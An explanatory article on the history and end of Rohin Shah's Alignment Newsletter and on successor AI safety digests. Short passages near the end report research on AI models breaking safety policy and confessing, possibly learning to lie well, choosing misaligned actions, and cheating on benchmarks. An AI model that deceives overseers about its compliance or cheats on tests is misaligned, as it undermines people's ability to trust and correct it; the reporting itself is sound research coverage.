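# The Alignment Newsletter: why it ended and who summarises AI safety research now

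## What was the Alignment Newsletter, and what was it worth to its readers?

The Alignment Newsletter was an email digest of research on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. AI safety is the wider field, which also covers misuse, robustness and monitoring. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, started the newsletter in April 2018 and wrote most of it, usually every week, until early 2022. He sent the last two issues in July 2022, after a long gap. It had over 2,600 subscribers by May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page. Shah wrote openly about the hours it took and his doubts about its value, so it is a good case for studying what it takes to maintain a reliable overview of a fast-growing literature.

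Alignment research appeared in several places. The newsletter's first issue covered OpenAI's charter, a programmer's blog post about reproducing a machine learning paper, a primer on voting theory from the discussion forum LessWrong, and several academic papers. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the Alignment Forum, a more specialised site for the same kind of post as LessWrong, launched in the same year as the newsletter. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), a later attempt to survey the field's output, drew on 372 full-length manuscripts from outside the preprint server arXiv, 494 transcripts of lectures and interviews, 582 wiki entries and 23 books.

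Shah began a doctorate in program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs. At the start of his fourth year he moved to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) because he had become convinced that building safe AI mattered, according to the introduction to his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*. At a CHAI seminar, somebody suggested that members take turns collecting new papers for one another. Shah was already doing this for himself, so he offered to do it for everybody. He also wrote summaries for his own notes, and thought it sensible to include them with advice on when the full paper was worth reading (Shah, 2019, *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*).

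For a little under two months, the emails went only to people at CHAI. By the fourth, Shah had found that he could not summarise every link, and from then on some went out without summaries. Issue 1 of the public version, dated 9 April 2018, went to Shah and one test recipient. By issue 2, after the announcement, there were 141 subscribers. Shah had deliberately started with a private trial because he thought people's willingness to try new things was a shared resource, and that readers would not have bothered to sign up for his newsletter if several others on alignment had already started and then stopped.

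### How an issue came together

Shah found material through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a tool for finding arXiv papers. By April 2019, Twitter kept showing him attention-grabbing posts instead of academic ones, and Arxiv Sanity, his main source of papers, had nearly stopped working for reasons he could not identify. In a reply to a reader of the EA Forum copy of *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he estimated that deciding whether an item belonged took about five minutes. Reading it properly and writing it up took longer.

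Shah put everything he kept into a spreadsheet, and a script he had written generated the email from it. The script stopped with an error if an item had an opinion but no summary, or if it did not recognise the summariser's name. When Richard Ngo volunteered to write summaries in September 2018 (Dan Hendrycks followed soon after), Shah only had to add a column for the summariser and change a few lines of code. Contributors were unpaid at first, but by September 2019 they could choose to be paid, as CHAI announced in *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019).

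Shah considered the spreadsheet the real product and the weekly email its changelog. A researcher could look up an unfamiliar paper and read the summary before deciding whether to open the paper, and someone writing a literature review could go through a category. He thought the spreadsheet was most useful for ideas in blog posts, where Google Scholar was little help. Shah used it a couple of times a week, but he had read nearly everything in it and had invented the categories, so he expected other people to find it less useful. He had not added work from before 2018, and he often skipped good papers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers, because he found them hard to understand.

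The email grouped items by category. The first issue opened with highlights for readers in a hurry, then ran from technical alignment through near-term concerns and policy to AI capabilities and news. Shah chose highlights for their usefulness to other alignment researchers rather than their importance. His *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021) gives the example of incremental progress in learning from human feedback, which could matter a great deal to the world and still not be worth a busy colleague's attention.

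A typical entry had a summary of the work and an opinion about it. For example, the first issue covered a paper by Abhinav Verma and colleagues on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. This usually produces a neural network that nobody can easily read. Verma's group instead searched for a short program that earned a high reward, using a conventionally trained network to guide the search. In a car-racing simulator, the winning program drove almost as well as the network, and it drove much better on a track that was new to both. In the opinion section, Shah urged people to read the paper, admitted to some bias because he had thought about this area a lot, and said he cared about the work because he expected AI systems to need something like the structure of a program to cope well with new situations.

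In other opinions, Shah gave plainer advice about what to read. He wrote that anyone who had nodded along with the summary of a short post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano would not get much more from the original. Over the years he moved from what he called "advertisements", which gave a paper's problem and results so that readers could decide whether to open it, to "explanations", which taught the key insight so that readers did not have to open the paper.

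Xiaohu Zhu translated the newsletter into Mandarin, and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, recorded each issue for the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*.

### The rule against strong criticism

Shah's colleagues at CHAI got a slightly different, private edition of the newsletter. It included his strong criticism of particular pieces of research, which he kept out of the public email. The same script could produce both editions.

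His main reason was that he did not trust his own first impressions. When he disliked a paper, he thought there was about a 90% chance that talking to its authors would improve his view of it. He expected the same to be true for any summariser, since authors know things about their approach that they leave out of the paper. He also thought the newsletter shaped the views of many people in the field, so he wanted to treat positions he rejected fairly and not argue against weak versions of them. Finally, he did not want to alienate anyone.

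He did include milder disagreements. In the first issue, he wrote that a post by Stuart Armstrong on corrigibility (roughly, an AI system's openness to correction) seemed to misunderstand Christiano's version of the idea, because Armstrong looked at outcomes while Christiano meant the system's motives.

Shah admitted that the rule had drawbacks. Leaving out part of what he believed made him more likely to give false impressions. Disagreement is also one of the main ways a field makes progress, though he thought the arguments could happen on the Alignment Forum or in conversation. A LessWrong reader called the rule sensible but felt less need to correct anything when the newsletter contained no strong negative opinions. So a rule that Shah adopted partly to limit the damage from his own mistakes also made it a little less likely that anyone would point them out. And when he didn't criticise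 a paper, subscribers couldn't tell whether he had no objections or had chosen not to voice them.

The harm that worried him most was an information cascade, in which many people believe something because others do and few have checked it. He thought nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, so they might all pick up a belief from it, notice that their colleagues shared it, and become far too confident. He judged the risk to be small because each issue held so many ideas that a single one was unlikely to catch on everywhere unless he repeated it often. One theme he did repeat was his opposition to the picture of AI risk associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that picture was still common among researchers after a year of newsletters. However, a year is a short time, and the survival of the older view does not show that nobody had adopted his without checking it.

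A LessWrong reader argued that clearly labelled opinions protect against this, since anyone can see that the summariser didn't write the paper. Shah was only partly persuaded. He replied that journalists are also distinct from the people they write about, and plenty of readers agree with them uncritically. He put more trust in the reader's other point, that this community was unusually alert to cascades. As a remedy, the reader proposed having two contributors write separate opinions on one paper. At least one later entry, on David Roodman's model of long-run economic growth in issue 105, included two opinions. The contributor Nicholas remained unsure what to conclude, while Shah took the model as a sign that explosive growth was plausible.

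### Fifteen hours an issue

After a year the newsletter had 889 subscribers. Just over half opened a typical issue, and 10–15% clicked a link in it. Shah guessed that even if most technical and policy researchers in AI safety had signed up, they would make up only 100 to 200 of the subscribers. He looked at a random sample of 25 subscribers to find out who the rest were. Six were researchers with no publicly visible interest in existential risk, five were people he could not easily trace, and the others included students and people at AI startups. He could rarely work out why people he did not already know had subscribed.

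Shah spent about 15 hours on each issue, or 700–800 hours over the year, and Ngo and Hendrycks added another two to five hours per issue. He would have done some of the reading anyway, so he separately counted the "extra hours" he spent only because the newsletter existed. These rose from four or five a week to between eight and ten as his own interest in reading papers declined, and totalled 300–400. Two of his research projects had together taken about as long, including the resulting papers, blog posts and talks.

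He weighed this against several benefits. He cared most that researchers would learn what was happening outside their own part of the field. Newcomers could build knowledge without a mentor. The newsletter might improve the reputation of AI safety among other AI researchers, and it made CHAI and Shah well enough known that people would listen to them later. Subscribers outside the field presumably got some value too, but he knew so little about it that he counted it as zero.

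Shah felt fairly confident only about the reputational gains, and he said that they alone would not have justified the work. For the other benefits, he had little evidence beyond thanks from people in the field. He received comments on the content about once every three or four weeks, not counting those from one colleague he talked to often. The list of issues on his *Alignment Newsletter* page at LessWrong also shows little response, with no comments on 34 of the first 52. Silence might have meant that readers agreed with him, or that they treated the email as a list of links. His best guess was that the newsletter was worth producing, but he saw a real chance that he would change his mind if he understood what people did with it.

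When Shah asked readers directly, their answers were warm. One LessWrong reader said they would not have known how else to find all the relevant new work. A college student was building up a knowledge base by looking up whatever was unfamiliar in the summaries. Several people described themselves as laypeople who skimmed to keep a rough picture of the field. Shah's CHAI colleague Rosie Campbell had already praised the summaries and "thoughtful opinions" in a blog post, *Ai Newsletters* (2018), and Shah credited the post with a jump of 36 subscribers in a week. None of this feedback came from a representative group, and Shah had not been writing mainly for skimmers.

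Shah's retrospective doesn't calculate how much time an issue had to save each reader to make up for the time he spent on it, but his numbers allow a rough estimate. About 450 people opened a typical issue in 2019, so fifteen hours of his time (900 minutes) required a saving of 2 minutes each. If only specialist researchers count, and there were 150 of them, each had to save 6 minutes. Counting only the eight to ten extra hours lowers these figures to a little over 1 minute and to 3 or 4 minutes.

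The bar is higher than it looks, because the newsletter had to save readers the time they spent reading it as well as the 2 or 6 minutes. Some people who opened the email may not have read it. Saving 150 people a few minutes each is also not equivalent to the research projects that Shah could have done with his hours. The larger problem is that the calculation counts only time saved, which is a poor measure of what he was trying to do. A researcher who would never have opened a paper from another subfield saves no time by reading a summary of it, but does learn something, which was Shah's aim.

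### The 2022 survey

Better evidence arrived just as the newsletter was ending. Issue 172, in July 2022, carried a request for readers to fill in an anonymous survey about resources for learning about alignment and keeping up with it. Daniel Filan, who hosts the AI X-risk Research Podcast (AXRP), ran the survey without giving his name so that respondents would not rate his podcast more kindly. He published the results that November in *Takeaways from a survey on AI alignment resources* (2022). Respondents ticked which of 24 resources they had spent more than 30 minutes on and rated each of those from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful). They also rated how likely they were to recommend it to a friend entering the field and to a paid alignment researcher. Of 139 people who gave details about themselves, 99 left usable ratings. Filan attributed the difference to his own mistake in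 setting up the survey, which permanently spoiled a respondent's results if they pressed the "back" button and changed a rating.

Filan reported an average rating for each resource and a total, which is the average multiplied by the number of raters. Filan's post does not list the number of raters, but dividing the total by the average gives an approximate figure. The groups below overlap.

| Respondents | Total usefulness | Average usefulness | Raters, by division |
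|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 117 ± 7 | 2.5 or below | 46 or more |
| People trying to enter the field | 76 ± 6 | below 2.7 | 28 or more |
| People spending time on technical alignment problems | 42 ± 5 | 2.6 ± 0.3 | about 16 |
| People paid for technical alignment research | 19 or below | 3.2 ± 0.4 | 6 or fewer |

Among all respondents, the newsletter had the fifth-highest total, behind the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, talks by researchers and Miles's videos. Paid researchers gave it their second-highest average, after the research programme AI Safety Camp. They were also fairly willing to recommend it to one another, at 3.0 on a scale where 3 means a 60–80% chance of doing so. It was not in the top group of resources that professionals or newcomers would recommend to a newcomer. That pattern fits Shah's aim of writing a technical digest for people who already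 knew the arguments.

However, the high score from professionals comes from at most six of the 30 people who said they were paid for such work. That number is surprisingly low given Shah's belief in 2019 that nearly everyone in the field read the newsletter, even allowing for three years of growth in the field and the months without an issue before issue 172. Anyone who found the survey through the newsletter was already a reader, which should have raised the number. Most of the people who rated it were not paid alignment researchers, and many were still trying to get into the field. Shah had listed newcomers among the beneficiaries in 2019, but when he started the newsletter he had not expected that benefit to be large.

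## Why did it stop, and could it have been kept going?

By the summer of 2019 Shah could no longer keep up. He was sending the newsletter every other week and had a backlog of more than 100 articles he wanted to include. In *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2019), he told readers that other work now seemed more important. He had become more optimistic about his own research and got less out of reading papers than at the start, and the field was publishing more.

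Shah wanted a publisher to assemble each issue, get it proofread and update the spreadsheet, and writers to choose articles and write about them. He asked writers for at least 20 summaries over time, including four in the first month. Someone with deep expertise in a topic he rarely covered, such as formal verification (proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified), could instead promise to cover six months of relevant papers. Applicants submitted a trial summary and opinion, and Shah expected the application to take one to four hours. He thought the arrangement had about an 80% chance of becoming long-term.

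Shah also wanted more variety of opinion. He had developed idiosyncratic beliefs since starting the newsletter, and he thought he had become worse at reading a post from its author's perspective. Having more writers would correct for that.

In August, Shah thought he could get a grant to pay people who helped, but worried that the paperwork and taxes might use up the time he saved. By 28 September, CHAI had announced that everyone helping could be paid. The newsletter then had eight active summarisers, and Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher. Contributors could be paid for well over half of the newsletter's life, so it was not a purely volunteer project that ran out of goodwill.

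As Shah had hoped, the scheme allowed weekly issues to resume and reduced the time he spent on them. New contributors were even easier to train than he had expected, but most wrote a fair number of good summaries and then effectively left. By April 2021, nine people besides Shah could in theory contribute, but over half had stopped writing summaries and the others wrote only occasionally, so Shah was still producing most of the content.

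Shah had expected to need new contributors from time to time. Six recruits who each wrote 20 summaries would produce 120, roughly enough to clear the 2019 backlog once. He chose not to keep recruiting on that scale, although he remained open to anyone who would commit to about 20 summaries. He said he had let a successful programme lapse because he now wanted to write a different kind of newsletter.

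### From an overview to one researcher's view

When Shah published his second retrospective, on 7 April 2021, the newsletter had 2,443 subscribers. About 39% opened a typical issue and 4% clicked a link. Both rates had fallen since 2019, but the number of people opening each issue had risen from about 450 to about 950. Shah wasn't too worried about the lower rates. Some early subscribers had presumably lost interest, and readers had less reason to click now that he summarised fewer items and explained them more fully. He was more puzzled that he had only reached issue 145, when a weekly schedule would have brought him to 157, because he had forgotten that the newsletter was fortnightly one summer.

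In 2019 he had expected the growing literature to overwhelm him. Instead, his summaries got longer and he covered fewer articles per issue than two years earlier. He gave entire issues to some subjects, such as "bio anchors", a method of forecasting advanced AI by comparing the computing power used to train it with estimates based on biology. He could do this because he had become much more selective. After a year and a half in AI safety, his views were still changing every couple of months. By 2021 he had a fairly firm framework, and he chose articles partly by how well they fitted it.

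Shah told readers that this made the newsletter a weaker guide to the field as a whole, though he still thought it was pretty good for that purpose. He said other researchers would probably choose quite a different set of articles, and he warned against treating his selection as a judgement on anyone's work.

One of Shah's reasons for recruiting writers in 2019 was that he saw his idiosyncratic views as a problem they could fix. Two years later he was content to write most of the newsletter himself because it had become a newsletter about his views. That probably made it more interesting to write, and the long explanations were useful to people who wanted to understand an idea without reading the paper. But it also made the newsletter much harder to hand over, since another editor could have continued a broad survey of new research but could not have supplied Shah's view of it.

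### Two more issues, then silence

The newsletter was slowing down before it stopped. Shah reached issue 145 in three years, an average of one every seven and a half days. The podcast edition of Shah's newsletter has issue 171 on 23 January 2022. That makes 26 more issues in about 42 weeks, or one every 11 days. (Podcast dates can differ from the dates of the emails.)

By issue 171, the last regular one, the newsletter's style had moved far from a list of links. The lead item covered a debate between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, the newsletter's first volunteer, about how hard alignment is. Shah summarised Yudkowsky's argument that AI systems able to make world-changing plans would lead to catastrophe by default. He also summarised Ngo's replies, including the suggestion that people could use less dangerous systems to do alignment research, and Yudkowsky's answers to them. Shah then gave three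 reasons for being more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

More than five months passed before issue 172, which the podcast carried on 5 July. Shah had not lost his subscribers in the meantime. He apologised in the issue for the gap, explaining that he had been very busy and was also "a bit tired of writing it". He intended to start again but would not promise a weekly issue. Issue 172 had no research summaries. It listed job openings, prizes and the survey on alignment resources. He would have liked to advertise these earlier, but their deadlines had not yet passed.

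Issue 173 followed on 21 July and returned to research. It opened with DeepMind's papers on its language models Gopher and Chinchilla. The Chinchilla paper showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training data they used. Shah explained the method and considered what the result meant for forecasts of advanced AI. He did not say that this would be the last issue.

Shah appears never to have published a closing notice or a later explanation. His more recent comments, collected in *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, discuss the automation of safety research and the risks of badly chosen charitable projects, but not the end of the newsletter. As late as May 2026, his EA Forum profile still described him in the present tense as writing summaries for it. The reasons he gave in issue 172 were for the five-month gap, so they explain the silence after issue 173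 only by inference. Being busy and tired is still the most likely explanation. Shah had moved from Berkeley to DeepMind by April 2021, which may have left him less time, but he kept the newsletter going for at least nine months afterwards and never blamed the job.

The ending seems inconsistent with the policy he set out in 2019, when he made a rolling commitment of three months. He could decide to stop at any time, but he would then continue the newsletter for another three months while he worked out what should happen to it. He neither renewed nor withdrew this commitment in his 2021 retrospective. If it still applied in 2022, he didn't keep it, and the newsletter never had the three months in which he might have found a successor.

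He adopted the policy for the same reason he had run a private trial, which was that newsletters that fizzle out make readers less willing to try others. He accepted that a newsletter might fail because nobody wanted it, since others could learn from that. He wanted to avoid one failing because its author had lost motivation, which is close to what happened. Still, the newsletter hardly failed early, since it ran to 173 issues, and anyone planning a successor could see from its subscriber numbers that people wanted one.

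The lack of an announcement caused some confusion. In the LessWrong discussion *What are the best non-LW places to read on alignment progress?*, one reader recommended Shah's newsletter, and another pointed out that it seemed to have stopped in July 2022. Future Matters, a newsletter about longtermism and existential risk, did announce its closure. Its editors said that writing the newsletter had taken considerably more time than they had expected and that they wanted to work on new projects.

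### What might have kept it going

Paying contributors had worked in 2019 and might have worked again if Shah had kept recruiting. By 2021 he had help with publishing and organisation from Arndt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and from Sawyer Bernath at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university research groups. But handing over the publishing could not save him much time, since it had taken about half an hour of the roughly fifteen hours he spent on each issue, and the newsletter still depended on him to write it.

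A commenter on the 2019 retrospective had suggested that editing the newsletter could soon be a full-time job, and that either a new publishing organisation or an existing institution could run it. They preferred a new organisation because readers would then worry less about getting the "spin" of DeepMind or any other host. Shah saw a high fixed cost and not much benefit. He replied that if he worked on the newsletter full-time, it would roughly double in length and people would not read most of it.

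That is a good argument against a longer newsletter, but continuity was the bigger problem. A paid editor could have produced issues of the same length during the months when Shah was busy, and trained a replacement before leaving. Nobody tried this. The reader's concern about independence also became more relevant once Shah worked at DeepMind. He said in issue 172 that the newsletter represented his own views, not his employer's, and then led issue 173 with two DeepMind papers. The papers were important, and an independent editor might well have chosen them too, but readers had to trust his judgement on that.

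The same reader suggested paying for an editor with a grant or subscriptions, citing Ben Thompson's business newsletter *Stratechery*, which they believed earned more than $1 million a year from readers paying $10 a month. Shah's audience was too small for subscriptions to be promising. At that price, paying an editor $60,000 a year would have taken 500 subscribers, before any other costs. That is about a fifth of the 2021 list and more than half of the people who opened a typical issue. A grant was more realistic, and Shah had already thought he could get one for contributors.

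Another reader wondered whether an AI company with a safety team already kept a database of the research and might take over the public one. Shah was 95% confident that nobody was doing this. He planned to keep adding links to the spreadsheet even when he couldn't summarise them, but he suspected that a full-time researcher like him would do more good by doing extra research than by summarising everything. This was a serious obstacle to every proposal that relied on researchers, because the better someone was at judging new work, the more their own research was likely to suffer if they spent fifteen hours a week on a digest.

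In early 2023, people on LessWrong again discussed who else could write the newsletter, in a thread about reviewing alignment research. Seb Farquhar, an alignment researcher, had suggested a journal that would pay for careful reviews and return a first set within two weeks. One commenter preferred to build on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and wanted LessWrong to hire part-time staff to bring in relevant work from elsewhere. They said that alignment newsletters "don't live", citing Shah's brief revival of his the previous summer, and proposed that the same staff could write one. They didn't think doing this well required Shah's competence. Someone replied that it takes "very rare skills", because summarising well is really hard and having relevant or interesting opinions about the papers is even harder.

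Shah's contributors are the best evidence on this disagreement, and they give some support to both sides. He found them easy to train, and most of them wrote good summaries, so the ability to summarise a paper can't be very rare. But Shah selected them through a written test, required some familiarity with the subject, and remained in charge of the result, so their work doesn't show that part-time staff could have picked the right papers and formed useful opinions about them without someone like him.

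A simpler digest depended on one person even though it had an institution's support. In August 2022, Zoe Williams began summarising the most popular posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong every week, with support from the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The series needed less expert judgement because it selected posts mostly by votes. *EA and LW Forums Weekly Summary* (2022) covered those with more than 40 karma, the forums' measure of readers' approval. After about eight months, Williams took a new job managing AI governance research at the same organisation, and the series paused. In *Hiatus EA and LW post summaries*, Williams explained the reason, pointed readers to alternatives and said that Rethink Priorities would work on a new format and hire someone else to run it. This was a more orderly stop than Shah's.

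Another forum user then automated much of the job in a day. Their script collected the previous week's posts with more than 50 karma and had GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, summarise them. This cost about $5, including experiments. When a post was too long for the model, the script cut pieces out of the middle until it fitted.

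## Which digests took over, and how long have they lasted?

One technical digest, the ML Safety Newsletter, was already running when Shah's newsletter lapsed. Dan Hendrycks started it in October 2021. He had written summaries for Shah since 2018 and was still contributing around that time. Issue 167 of Shah's newsletter, *Concrete ML safety problems and their relevance to x-risk*, has his summary of a paper he had written with three colleagues to make the case for safety to machine learning researchers in general.

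Hendrycks's own ML Safety Newsletter had the same aim. In its first issue, *ICLR Safety Paper Roundup*, he promised a monthly digest of empirical safety research that mainstream machine learning researchers would find palatable. The issue drew on papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and grouped them under headings such as robustness and monitoring. Shah had written for people already working on alignment and had covered forum posts as well as papers.

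The ML Safety Newsletter did not stay monthly. By issue 2 (*Adversarial Training*), Hendrycks had dropped the word "monthly" from its description. By issue 8 (*MLSN #8*), the stated author was the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which Hendrycks directs. Issue 10 covered attacks on the language model Llama 2, so it came out no earlier than July 2023. Issue 14 appeared around the middle of 2025, judging by a June 2026 entry in a newsletter directory (Reletter's *ML Safety Newsletter*), which makes four issues in roughly two years. Issues 15 to 18 came faster, between about September 2025 and February 2026. Reletter names Alice Blair as Hendrycks's co-author.

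Issue 19 of the ML Safety Newsletter, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, advertised a fellowship with a deadline of 24 March 2026, so CAIS must have sent it before then. If the newsletter had been monthly, it would have reached issue 54 by that March. CAIS seems not to have sent issue 20 by December.

### What happened to the opinions

In late 2021 Hendrycks and Shah both covered a call for grant proposals from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Hendrycks listed the four research areas and the deadline in two sentences. Shah summarised each area and said how much money applicants could ask for. In a labelled opinion, he said he liked all four directions and was excited to see what would come of them, according to the Alignment Newsletter Podcast.

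The ML Safety Newsletter has never had a section like that, though its writers do interpret results. In the first issue, Hendrycks covered TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Larger models did worse on it, and he concluded that simply training more capable models might make the problem worse.

Recent entries in the ML Safety Newsletter have a one-line summary, an account of the work and a passage headed "Why This Matters". The lead entry in issue 19 describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to confess to breaking its safety policy. In a quarter of the training runs, the model did a task and then reported on its compliance. A separate model judged the report, and GPT-5 earned its reward for an accurate confession whether or not it had broken the rules. The newsletter warns that developers who used confessions to train away bad behaviour would also be selecting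 for models that lie well. It also says the method shows promise.

That account is useful, and Shah might have included a similar warning in an opinion. But the "Why This Matters" passages mostly give reasons to care about a paper, as the heading suggests. In ML Safety Newsletter's item on *Prophet Arena*, a benchmark that scores AI systems on forecasting world events, the passage explains how valuable good forecasts would be. Readers who want to judge the benchmark itself have to rely on the summary, which at least explains why models cannot have memorised the answers.

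Issue 19 also covers a method of compressing a model's weights that would make them easier to steal from a data centre. CAIS discloses in the entry that some of the researchers worked there, then says that earlier analyses had significantly underestimated the danger. As with the DeepMind papers in Shah's last issue, readers have to trust a publisher's judgement of its own research.

### A news digest that kept to its schedule

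CAIS has published its other newsletter, the AI Safety Newsletter, far more regularly. It told ML Safety Newsletter readers about this new, non-technical publication in *MLSN #9* in spring 2023. In the next MLSN issue, CAIS described it as more frequent, broader than technical papers and written for a wider audience. The AI Safety Newsletter has since reached issue 86, dated 24 November 2026. Over the same period, CAIS published 11 issues of the ML Safety Newsletter.

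In spring 2026 the AI Safety Newsletter appeared about every three weeks. From 21 July to 24 November, CAIS published ten issues exactly two weeks apart. Laura Hiscott is the first-named writer of all twelve issues from June onwards, so the work may still fall mainly on one person. However, the newsletter has already continued through a change of writers, which Shah's never did. Four people signed the second issue, according to the list in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* on the EA Forum, and only Hendrycks among them signed the recent issues.

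Unlike the Alignment Newsletter, the AI Safety Newsletter leads with news. Its twelve lead headlines from June to November 2026 are about events such as Anthropic's plans to go public, the US midterm elections and AI-driven cyberattacks, and none is about a research paper. Research appears lower down, such as a benchmark in issue 82 that tests how readily models cheat. A staff writer can report on an election without spending years forming views on alignment first, and there is always more news for the next issue. CAIS sends readers who want "highly technical safety news" to the ML Safety Newsletter.

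### A pledge to announce the end

Apart Research, an organisation that runs AI safety hackathons, tried to produce a weekly research digest. In October 2022, after seven weeks of releasing four-to-six-minute videos, it added a podcast and an email edition under the name ML Safety Updates. Apart's staff thought a lot of relevant work, such as research on cybersecurity or legislation, never reached the forums alignment researchers used.

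Before launching the email edition, they listed the competing sources. These were Shah's newsletter, with three issues so far that year; the ML Safety Newsletter, which they called monthly although Hendrycks had stopped describing it that way; Quintin Pope's roughly weekly paper reviews, which they admired; and occasional posts by the blogger Scott Alexander. They concluded that the existing digests either favored particular topics or had fallen behind.

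Apart also published a list of ways its series could do harm. A weekly deadline might lead its writers to misrepresent someone's research, so they opened each script to comments and corrections. They worried about reinforcing existing ways of thinking about AI safety and about giving the field a bad name among other researchers. They also worried that they would stop and that nobody else would start a series because theirs had existed, a concern similar to Shah's about newsletters that fizzle out. They promised to announce it if they stopped and ask others to take over, and to publicise the shutdown widely if nobody did.

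The updates were brisk, and the writers mixed their own views into the text. In *Robustness and Evolution*, from early 2023, they reported a criticism of two standard methods for explaining a model's outputs, then added that reverse-engineering the network looked significantly more promising for detecting anomalies.

The series lasted about seven months as an email. Its last issue advertised a hackathon on 26 May, which dates it to spring 2023. Apart ended that issue by thanking readers and asking them to subscribe for news of its programmes. It does not appear to have announced that it was stopping or to have asked for a successor, so it seems not to have kept its promise. In June 2026, three years after the last of the 31 issues, Reletter's directory entry *Apart Research* still described the Apart Newsletter as active and weekly.

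The fear of deterring successors seems exaggerated. In Issue 27, one of its last, Apart told readers about several other AI safety newsletters that were just starting, and more have begun since. Nobody can count the people who were put off, but a lapsed digest may do more harm by leaving readers unsure whether anyone still covers the field than by deterring new editors.

### One researcher's monthly selection

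Of the newer digests, AI Safety at the Frontier is the closest to what Shah used to write. Johannes Gasteiger, a safety researcher who has worked at Anthropic, picks a paper of the month and several highlights, a selection he calls "obviously, subjective". In *Paper Highlights, February '25* (2025), he described the digest's scope as mainly machine learning research on frontier models, mostly from arXiv and conferences. That leaves out most of the forum posts that Shah thought were hardest to find by other means.

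Gasteiger gives his opinions without labelling them. AI Safety at the Frontier's *Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) includes a study of whether writing about AI in a model's training data affects how the model behaves. The researchers trained several models that differed only in this material, then asked them how they would act in various situations. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing the writing about AI reduced this to 31%, and adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced it to 9%. Gasteiger notes that the study relied on multiple-choice questions and small models, and that the researchers trained each version only once, so chance could account for some of the differences. He still considers the central finding well supported. Readers can judge from this entry how much weight to put on the paper, which is harder to do from "Why This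 Matters".

Anthropic researchers co-wrote five of the seven papers in that issue, and one of the other two came from Google DeepMind. This may just reflect who publishes the most safety research on frontier models. But any digest written by one researcher at an AI company raises the same question about independence that Shah faced.

It may also have the same weakness. Gasteiger published every month from September 2025 through the January 2026 edition. Reletter's *AI Safety at the Frontier* lists that edition as the 29th issue and still showed it as the newest in June 2026, four months after it appeared. This doesn't prove that he stopped, because the directory had also missed issue 19 of the ML Safety Newsletter, but no later issue has been found.

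### Letting software do the reading

The Guardrail, a weekly digest of AI safety papers from arXiv, automates the search for papers to reduce the editor's workload. It began on 12 January 2026 and came out every Monday until at least 30 March. It is unclear whether it continued after that. The totals reported in eleven issues add up to 9,716 papers reviewed and 110 selected, or about one in 88.

The Guardrail reports reviewing 664 papers in one week of January. At Shah's rate of five minutes an item, that would have taken 55 hours, not counting writing time, so no editor working as he did could match it.

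The Guardrail (2026) scores each featured paper out of ten for significance, novelty, quality and overall, but does not say who or what awards the scores. The January issue looks automated, since four of its five main summaries break off mid-sentence. All five featured papers received 9.0 overall, 9.0 for novelty and 8.0 for quality. Two received 10 for significance and three received 9, which made no difference to the overall score. Each paper also comes with a sentence on why it matters, which is always praise. Readers therefore have little way to tell why these papers were chosen, or whether the 654 left out were worse.

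Automated digests can be more detailed than this. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) has articles of about 900 to 1,000 words with detailed notes on sources, and the notes read as though software produced at least part of them. One article covers a study of "activation oracles", language models trained to read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. The researchers built an oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and used it to examine other models with the same fixation. It scored about 0.19 for detecting the fixation, while an oracle built from an ordinary model scored about 0.65. The article explains why this might happen and notes that the researchers had tested a worst case.

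The notes underneath list which sources the digest's author, human or AI, read in full and which only as an abstract, and they distinguish figures printed on a chart from those estimated from bar heights. Shah never gave his readers comparable notes. The study was a LessWrong post with 15 karma and no comments when the digest's author checked it, so a digest that selected by votes, like Zoe Williams's, would have skipped it then.

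| Digest | Writer or host | Intended frequency | Issues | Latest known issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML Safety Newsletter | Hendrycks, later with Blair; CAIS | Monthly at first | 19 since October 2021 | By 24 March 2026 |
| AI Safety Newsletter | CAIS staff | More often than the technical digest | 86 since 2023 | 24 November 2026 |
| Apart Newsletter (ML Safety Updates) | Apart Research | Weekly | 31 | Spring 2023 |
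| AI Safety at the Frontier | Gasteiger | Monthly | 29 | January 2026 edition |
| The Guardrail | Not stated | Weekly | 12 since January 2026 | 30 March 2026 |

### Can a model tell which research matters?

The case for automated selection gets stronger as the literature grows. The Guardrail reported reviewing 1,352 papers in its busiest week, in early February 2026.

Finding relevant papers is easier than judging which ones are worth a busy researcher's time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking AI models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four experienced researchers independently scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that the researchers felt strongly confident about, and only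 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Guessing would give 50%, and two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did about that well. The authors estimate that another human researcher would have agreed on 77%. Fable 5's agreement rose to 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. The authors think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

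Baig and colleagues put agreement between researchers at only 53% before the discussions and the filtering. Some disputes were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because one person had misread the proposal. The 77% applies only to pairs chosen because people felt sure about them and saw a large difference. On closer calls, experts may disagree with each other nearly as often as they agree. These results suggest Shah was right to warn that other researchers would choose quite different articles from his. They also make it harder to say what an automated selector should aim for.

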